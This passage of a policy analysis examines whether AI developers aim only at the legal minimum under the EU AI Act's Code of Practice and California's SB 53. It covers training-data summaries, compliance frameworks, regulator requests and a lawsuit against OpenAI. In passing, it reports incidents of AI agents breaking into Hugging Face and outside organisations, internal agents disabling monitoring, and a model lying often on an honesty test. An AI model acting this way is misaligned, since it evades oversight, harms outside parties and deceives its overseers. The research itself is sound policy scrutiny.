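By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's list. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and several small European firms, but no Chinese company. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went far beyond the AI Act.

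The Code is one way of meeting the Act, and signing it saves a company work, even if Kaplan is right that signing is itself over-compliance. The European Commission says it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. In the Code's early days, the AI Office also promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

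A company that wanted to do only the legal minimum would have good reasons to sign the code of practice. Signing shows which route to compliance a company chose, and Meta's refusal to sign doesn't put it below the minimum.

Signing also seems to make little difference to how much a company discloses. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories scored higher on explaining how a model should be used (63% against 47%), but lower on training data (45% against 51%) and on computing power and energy (6% against 17%). *MÖVE* offers a plausible explanation for the lower scores. More of the non-signatories' models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and developers have to document more about models released that way.

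### Summaries of training data

Outsiders can most easily check the duty to publish a summary of the content used to train each model. The AI Office issued a six-page template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. It covers public and private datasets, websites the company crawled (copied automatically), users' data and synthetic data. A company must publish its summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, as Slaughter and May explain.

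OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect. Four months later, the policy group Open Future reported in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it could find no meaningful summary of the training data for GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in the documents that accompany each model.

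An exhaustive search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. One was Microsoft's, for a small model called Phi, and the others came from groups such as Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project. In March, the same three researchers wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. They suspected the companies of taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it. That month, according to Bertuzzi (2026), an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including through the summary.

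For those months, several of the largest companies were below the legal minimum on a clearly mandatory duty. The cost model predicts this, because with no prospect of a fine, the only penalty was the embarrassment the companies expected, which was apparently too small to make them comply.

The number of summaries rose as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80.

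Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, and several of those cover models from 2023, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which makes the total less impressive. The summaries for these older models weren't due until August 2027, so Microsoft published them earlier than the law required. It did not exceed the law's requirements on quality, though, and its summary for Phi-4, another older model, received the only F in the lab's table.

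The lab grades each summary separately for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. It also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and don't have one. The table combines the lab's counts with the Commission's list of signatories.

| Company | Code of Practice | Summaries found | Models apparently without one | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
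| OpenAI | Signed | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Signed | 9 | 6 | C, one C+ | D+ |
| Google | Signed | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | Signed | 20 | 1 | C+, one D | C to F |
| Mistral | Signed | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | None listed | C and C+ | C |
| Meta | Refused | 3 | None listed | C | D+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Not a signatory | 2 | None listed | A and B+ | A+ |

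All 13 companies with a model on the list of missing summaries signed the whole Code. This is weaker evidence against the signatories because the list is incomplete. It leaves out Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei, although the AI Accountability Lab had noted in August that it could find no summaries from them. Some of the 46 models may also not need their own summary. Google publishes a single summary for a family of models, and OpenAI might argue that the summary for GPT-5.6 Luna also covers its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lab thinks Sol should have its own.

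### How much the summaries reveal

To grade a summary, the lab answers 242 questions about it, such as whether the company gives a contact address and whether its links work. The researchers weight each question from 1 to 25 by how important they think it is. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, a C+ means a score of 60% to 74% and a C means 50% to 59%. The lab calls a C+ adequate, a C marginal and a D+ inadequate.

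By December, the lab had graded 64 summaries. All 21 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI received a C or C+ for transparency. The 13 summaries that earned a B+ or better came from smaller companies, open research projects and Poland's digital ministry.

This cluster fits floor-targeting, but the 21 documents represent only about five decisions, because a company tends to fill in the template the same way each time. Nobody knows where the legal line falls on the lab's scale, and no court or regulator has yet decided whether a C is enough. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote that four of the first five summaries clearly met the Act's standard and only Microsoft's failed. The lab's later view is that low-quality summaries may be in breach.

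The summaries seem to fall short of the template on at least one point. The template asks companies to list websites they crawled, and in August the lab found that no provider had named any. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so website owners can't tell whether their sites were included. Mistral didn't identify its crawlers, and website owners need that information to block them. Some statements were too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

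One innocent explanation is that companies weren't sure what the template required. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that the template's instruction to list the top 10% of crawled websites caused confusion about its scope. That could explain why a company gave an incomplete list, but not why it gave no list at all.

A better explanation is that disclosure is riskier for some companies than for others. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had taken users' comments to train its models. A company that names the websites it copied may give evidence to future plaintiffs and show rivals where to find good data. An open research project faces much less of this risk, and it attracts users partly by being open about its data. In the cost model, openness gives such a project a high *b*, while each further line of the summary adds to a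 frontier developer's risk and brings it little benefit.

The lab's questions mostly test whether a company has filled in the template's fields properly, so even an A+ largely means that it did what the template asks. According to Slaughter and May, the AI Office presented the template as a minimal baseline and in places encouraged companies to say more. Some summaries may do so, but the lab's scores wouldn't distinguish them from ones that are merely complete.

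### Letters from the AI Office

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Accounts differ on who received what and on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 29 August date can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

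TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, had said more than 30 companies received requests, counting all subjects together. Mondaq gives that figure for questions about training data. In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

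According to Mondaq, the companies in the second group had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If so, a company could apparently stay off the list by publishing a thin summary or talking to the regulator. Gujarat's factories similarly faced an unwritten limit well above the legal one. A company that watched the AI Office's first move might reasonably conclude that the real minimum was lower than the template. The AI Office may have started with the clearest cases, though. In early December, the lab reported that it was still investigating compliance with the duty.

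The letters may have prompted companies that had ignored the duty to publish summaries. In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies had received requests, but she didn't say which companies or what the requests were about. Some of the summaries also cover models released after August.

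The safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission at first declined to name the recipients because these were "simple requests for information". In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. "Simple" describes the legal form of the request, and a company can still be fined for a misleading answer. Virkkunen added that the AI Office had sent instructions on how to carry out an outside evaluation. Before that, a company could claim not to know what an adequate evaluation looked like. The instructions make the legal minimum clearer, both for companies that want to exceed it and for those that aim only to meet it.

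Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office's requests to the two companies concerned two sets of incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to the companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. This is the closest thing in the public record to a regulator's view that a leading developer did too little on safety. But the account is second-hand, and a company can provide too little documentation to answer a regulator's questions without having broken any rule.

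Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The answer probably depends on where the models were at the time, because the Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, and the agents were running in the companies' own tests. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, though it had no duty to report it in California. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, OpenAI did more than EU law required too; otherwise, it did exactly what the law required.

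By early December 2026, no fine or formal finding against any company had become public. The requests can lead to more serious steps, but the European Commission says the AI Office regards technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". The Commission told companies that in one important way nothing would change in August. Its tone was sharper after the summer's incidents, when a spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment.

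### Why outsiders can't judge the safety duties

Training-data summaries are public, but signatories send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. Under the Code, signatories are expected to publish shortened versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

Two signatories could each publish a 20-page framework, while one sends the AI Office a model report with months of test results and the other sends a few pages that repeat the framework. The public would see no difference. Most signs that a company is aiming at the legal minimum, such as copying the Code's wording or shifting effort to whatever the regulator checks, would appear only in the private documents. Outsiders therefore cannot observe safety compliance, however confident a company's announcements are.

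The AI Office can observe the companies, and with only about ten to follow on safety, it should get to know each one well. But according to Agence Europe, it had 140 staff earlier in 2026, and 40 of them worked on AI safety. That is about four for each company. Virkkunen said that the models were becoming harder to assess and that the work took time and a high level of expertise.

The AI Office relies mostly on what companies write. The readings in Gujarat became more accurate when engineers went back to repeat them, and the Commission plans something similar. In September, etailment reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to depend on developers' accounts. Until those are working, the AI Office too may have trouble telling a company that tests its model thoroughly from one that just sends a well-written report.

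### An outside measure of transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures a broader kind of openness than the Act requires. It scores companies on 100 indicators covering how they built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, published four months after the EU duties took effect, its 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in the previous edition, in 2024.

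IBM scored 95, followed by Writer, a maker of business software, with 72. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Meta's score had fallen from 60 in 2024, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

The fall is weak evidence that leading companies disclosed less once a law set a minimum. The researchers changed the indicators between the editions and added several secretive companies, so part of the drop comes from these changes. The trend towards secrecy also began before the duties did. Blankvoort and colleagues attribute it to the race between developers, which led them to hide their data for competitive advantage and to avoid lawsuits. Nothing in the index suggests that the Act made the secrecy worse.

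The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have no incentive to lead. That is close to aiming at the legal minimum, except that the companies would be aiming for whatever level avoids bad publicity, which need not depend on the law.

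The seven companies that signed the whole Code averaged 49, and the other six averaged 31. But IBM and Writer account for most of the difference, and the other five signatories averaged 36. Companies that were more open may also have been more willing to sign.

IBM's case suggests that a missing document is not always a sign of secrecy. The AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for any of four models in IBM's Granite series, although IBM leads the transparency index by 23 points. If IBM did not publish any, it fell formally below the legal minimum while being more open in substance than nearly every company that complied.

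### Slow learners or reluctant ones

The companies may instead have done poorly because they are still learning. The Code and the template appeared weeks before the duties began. The AI Office told signatories to expect patience, and Mätzler describes its approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. The number of summaries rose from five to 80 in eleven months. First attempts at new kinds of documents are often bad, and a company might sensibly wait for a regulator to say what it wants before investing much in them.

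Learning probably explains some of the delay, but it doesn't explain well which developers were late. If the task was hard to learn, the best-funded companies should have managed it first. Instead, a Swiss public project and small teams of open-source developers had published good summaries by January, while OpenAI and Google had published none.

Companies that were learning should also produce better summaries over time. OpenAI's six graded summaries, for models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, all have the same grades, C+ and D+. Anthropic's eight also have the same grades as one another, except that the one for Haiku 5.5 reached a C+ for transparency. This is a weak test, because a C+ covers a range of 15 points, so a summary could improve without its grade changing, and OpenAI's series spans nine months at most. Careful developers' grades can also fall. The Swiss project's transparency grade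 dropped from A to B+ on its second model.

The gaps companies have left are harder to explain by inexperience. Anthropic has a summary for each of its listed models from Opus 4.7 onwards, so it knows how to write one. But when the lab checked in December, it still couldn't find summaries for six earlier models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, all released after the duty began. A company that had only been slow to learn the rule could have added them later.

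## The early record under US state transparency laws

California's SB 53 is a loose form of management-based regulation, in which each large developer writes the safety framework that binds it. California therefore has no template for these frameworks, whereas in the EU anyone can compare a company's training-data summary with the AI Office's template. A company that wanted to do only the legal minimum could limit its obligations mainly when drafting, by promising as little as the statute allows in words too vague for anyone to prove a breach, and would then comply with what it had written.

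California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. A company may satisfy this wording on outside assessors by writing that it decides case by case whether to use them. Singer, Ziosi and their Carnegie co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

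Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and rates it no higher than "partial" on any of them. It concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". Some of the low marks are for matters the law was not meant to cover, such as rights over training data.

### Two documents instead of one

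Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to SB 53 by writing a second document, a compliance framework published to satisfy a particular law. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

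OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) described the new document as focused on "specific regulatory obligations" and its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In the new document's introduction, OpenAI says it designed the document "to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. OpenAI thus states plainly that the document aims at the legal minimum, but it may run far more tests than the document mentions.

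California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own "frontier AI framework". OpenAI and Anthropic have each named a compliance document as that framework, separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If a court accepts this, the state can't use that provision to fine either company for breaking its separate policy.

A court might not accept that the voluntary policies fall outside SB 53's framework requirements. The law defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies fit that description too. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases. The statute separately forbids materially false statements about how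 a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so a company that secretly ignored its voluntary policy would still run a legal risk.

There is a good argument for keeping two documents. Suppose a promise to let outsiders test every model is worth 0.3 to a company in reputation, but making it enforceable adds 0.5 in expected legal costs. The company would leave the promise out of a single framework, but with two it could put the promise in the voluntary one and gain the 0.3. The public would get a promise that the state can't enforce, which may be better than no promise.

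The counterargument is that the law was supposed to stop companies from withdrawing such promises. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. In December, it wrote that the law ensured these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition grew. Two months later, it revised its voluntary policy to remove its promise to pause. It didn't do this quietly, since it announced and defended the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. Still, the law gave the public no way to hold Anthropic to the promise.

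Anthropic has also strengthened its voluntary policy since SB 53 took effect. The version of 29 April 2026 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). SB 53 does not require this, so the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had settled for the legal minimum.

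Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than its voluntary policy. The voluntary policy's thresholds, listed in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, are for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In the compliance framework, Anthropic also assesses hacking, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. The legal requirements may have led it to write about dangers its own policy didn't cover, though it may have been testing for some of them anyway.

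Anthropic updates its legally binding compliance framework to match its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026, six days after a new version of the policy dropped the pause commitment, it revised the framework's risk tiers in all four categories. In June and July, it revised thresholds in the framework to fit newer versions of the policy. Zhu (2026) reproduces the changelog of these revisions in *Silent Revision*, but found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework from the portal that hosts it, so readers there can't check whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

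### OpenAI's wording beside the statute's

OpenAI's compliance framework follows SB 53 closely in places. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI lists the same four crimes in the same order, though it puts them in its definition of loss of control. The table compares the two texts on six subjects.

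| Subject | SB 53 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Outside assessors | Describe the approach to using them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
| Internal use of models | Describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from it | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they get round oversight |
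| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once every 12 months |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Publish the changes and justifications in a changelog within 30 days |
| Stopping a release | No requirement to stop | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless further safeguards reduce it enough |

The rows on outside assessors and internal use look most like what a company aiming at the legal minimum would write. OpenAI has often used outside assessors, so it could have promised to use them for its most dangerous models. Instead it wrote that it "may" do so, which is not a commitment it can break. On internal use, the document seems narrower than the statute. SB 53 covers all catastrophic risk from internal use and gives evasion of oversight as one example, while OpenAI addresses only that example, and only in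 some cases. OpenAI published this wording weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

In the last row, by contrast, OpenAI goes beyond SB 53, which doesn't require a company to hold back any model. But the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to stop when a risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy both. The Code also requires a changelog, so OpenAI has to exceed California's minimum in these two rows to meet the EU's.

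Companies can copy a statute's wording for innocent reasons. They also had a sample framework to work from, published by METR (2025), that marks which clauses derive from SB 53 and which from the Code of Practice. Two companies' documents may have similar wording only because both companies consulted it.

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which updates are needed. Safety staff can propose changes, and two boards oversee the major ones. This arrangement makes sense for a legal document, but it lets the framework diverge more easily from the work of the people who test the models.

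### Two complaints against OpenAI

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had not yet published a separate compliance framework, so the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding.

OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

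OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when a High rating in cybersecurity comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in tests and that its internal experts agreed.

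Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already ranked first on a benchmark of autonomous work. It argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

OpenAI treated two uncertain measurements in opposite ways in its *GPT-5.3-Codex* report. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it judged the results of substitute tests good enough to conclude that the model lacked it, which let it avoid another set of safeguards. OpenAI's experts may have had better grounds for the judgement about autonomy, but nobody outside the company can check.

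The case also shows how much a company gains from writing its own rule. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, but no court has decided whether the same should apply to a safety framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face break-in, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had the required protections in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

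The Midas Project made its second complaint in September, this time relying on the new compliance framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

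OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had published the models' test results under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. It said this framework remained its foundation and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had brought to public attention.

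The compliance framework weakens the complaint in some respects. It sets out tiers for only three of the four categories, because OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover manipulation. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for the risk of AI improving itself, which the Preparedness Framework covers.

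The core of the complaint is harder to answer. In its compliance framework, OpenAI commits to recording the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model, which it identifies as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. Under the statute, the report must summarise the assessments a company made under its framework, and their results, by the time of release. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for these models, a reader should be able to find the result in those reports.

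OpenAI wrote this commitment itself and could have made it looser. If the Midas Project is right, the company fell below its own minimum within about a month of setting it. That differs from aiming at the legal minimum and resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman described, in which a document exists but has little effect on how people work. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's safety staff kept using the framework they knew, and nobody connected the new one to the release process.

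The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other companies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's own account in Model Republic, describes a clear breach by xAI before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models.

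### What 710 commitments show

The broadest study of how companies rewrite their promises is by Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, who collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, counting anything from "we must" to "we may" as a commitment.

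For each commitment in an older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the next one. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Rewording with the same force didn't count. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of the revision would learn of the change.

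Three examples show how the coding worked:

- Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counted this weakening as announced.
- Microsoft replaced a discussion of its framework every six months with one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned adjusting the schedule, but not whether reviews would become more or less frequent. Zhu counted this as partly announced.
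- OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the next version, only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the difference. Zhu counted this as silent.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies gave some explanation for eight pairs of versions. In those pairs, they failed to identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) under Zhu's strict test, which treats a partly announced change as unannounced. The figure was 30% under the lenient test, which counts only changes the company didn't mention even in general terms.

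Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. Under the strict test, a reader would have missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Most of this difference comes from partial announcements, since the figures under the lenient test are 33% and 30%, too close to tell apart. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous ability levels. In the same revision, it removed an example that defined a substantial acceleration of AI progress as a doubling of its speed.

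Longer explanations weren't much more informative. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3 of its policy, but the explanation still failed the strict test for 58 of 86 material changes. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for most of its other revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

### Before and after the law took effect

If SB 53's duty to justify material changes had made revisions easier to follow, the share of unannounced changes should have fallen after 1 January 2026.

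| Measure | Later version published before 2026 | Later version published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes unannounced, strict test | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
| Material changes unannounced, lenient test | 23% | 35% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% (113 of 144) | 72% (117 of 162) |

The share of unannounced changes didn't fall. Zhu warns that the strict and lenient figures can't support a causal claim because they rest on only three pairs of versions before the law and five after. One of the five belongs to Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover, but the strict figure for 2026 is still 67% without it.

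Zhu attributes the result partly to the law, which lets a company justify a revision by giving its reasons without listing what it changed. Zhu therefore recommends requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. The two-document split suggests another explanation, that the duty may not apply to some of these revisions. The largest revision in the 2026 group was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic no longer treats as its framework under SB 53.

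The figures on weakening don't support crowding out, because the share of changes that weakened commitments was slightly smaller after the law took effect. If the law had led companies to relax, that share should have grown. Companies were already weakening their commitments before any state could fine them.

### How far to trust the figures

The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Meta's 2026 revision weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57, so a reader could easily consider it an improvement. The study also doesn't weight commitments by importance, so dropping a minor procedure counts as much as dropping a promise to pause.

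AI models did much of the coding. A Claude model, made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the first pass and repeated it three times, and two other Claude models checked a sample of 50. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other human independently coded any of the material. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Two of the models agreed closely with the final codes on whether a commitment had become weaker. On whether the company had announced the change, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

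The main results held up under most of the checks. The share of weakenings stayed between 67% and 78% with any one developer left out. When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, so it depends heavily on judgement. The strict figure was also lower, at 49%, when Zhu counted whole sections of a document instead of single commitments.

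Zhu can't say whether 64% is high, because nobody has measured how often banks or chemical companies revise their safety manuals without announcing each change. The study also covers only what companies wrote, so a company that dropped a promise may have kept the practice. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to conceal anything.

### Microsoft's schedule and xAI's missing number

One of the changes in Zhu's data bears directly on whether AI companies aim at the legal minimum. In February 2026, Microsoft moved its framework discussions from every six months to every twelve, and explained in its changelog that this was "to align with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval between reviews that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice allow.

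This is the clearest case in the American record of a company doing more than the law later required, then cutting back to the legal minimum. Microsoft named regulation as the reason. The loss is small, since Microsoft can still meet more often and a discussion takes little effort. The change is also only one clause in one company's document. But none of the industrial studies caught a firm doing this, and here a single sentence in a changelog revealed it.

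xAI's case is less clear. In its framework of December 2025, the company still had a numerical limit on dishonesty, which required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK. The version of June 2026 has no such number. xAI wrote instead that it judges whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety. A company that had already broken its own numerical rule once had an obvious reason to remove it when breaking it became punishable. The new wording also resembles the Code of Practice, though, and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so the company may have been adapting the document for Europe.

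This revision made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened a commitment, and Zhu found no explanation for it from xAI. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification" of a framework, but if these changes amount to one, xAI should have published a justification by the end of July. It may have published one that Zhu didn't find.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

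The suit relies on general laws much older than the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta invokes a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community. Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53. State officials had already concluded in August that the break-in didn't meet that law's threshold for an incident report.

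Bonta's office says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered detailed questions about this and other incidents. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office.

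No court has ruled on any of this, and the claim that AI development can be a public nuisance may fail. But the suit already affects the fifth condition for floor-targeting, that the authority checks whether companies meet the legal minimum and little else. A company that had done everything SB 53 requires could face the same suit. It could also lose profits or have to change how it trains models under a court order, and either would be far worse for it than the statutory fine.

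The suit could also make companies more careful about what they promise. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety assurances deceptive. If he wins on that point, a company could be held liable for breaking a promise in a voluntary policy, even if SB 53 does not cover it. Some companies would then keep their promises, while others would make fewer.

In the complaint, Bonta notes that in early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may matter for SB 53 itself, because agents used inside the company fit the deception clause in the law's definition of a critical safety incident better than agents in a hacking test did. The clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, however. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records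 law.

### A fine worth a few minutes of income

In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. At that rate, the company takes in about $133,000 a minute, and less than eight minutes of revenue would cover California's maximum fine for a violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
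| California, per violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, per later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $2.1 billion | 11 days |

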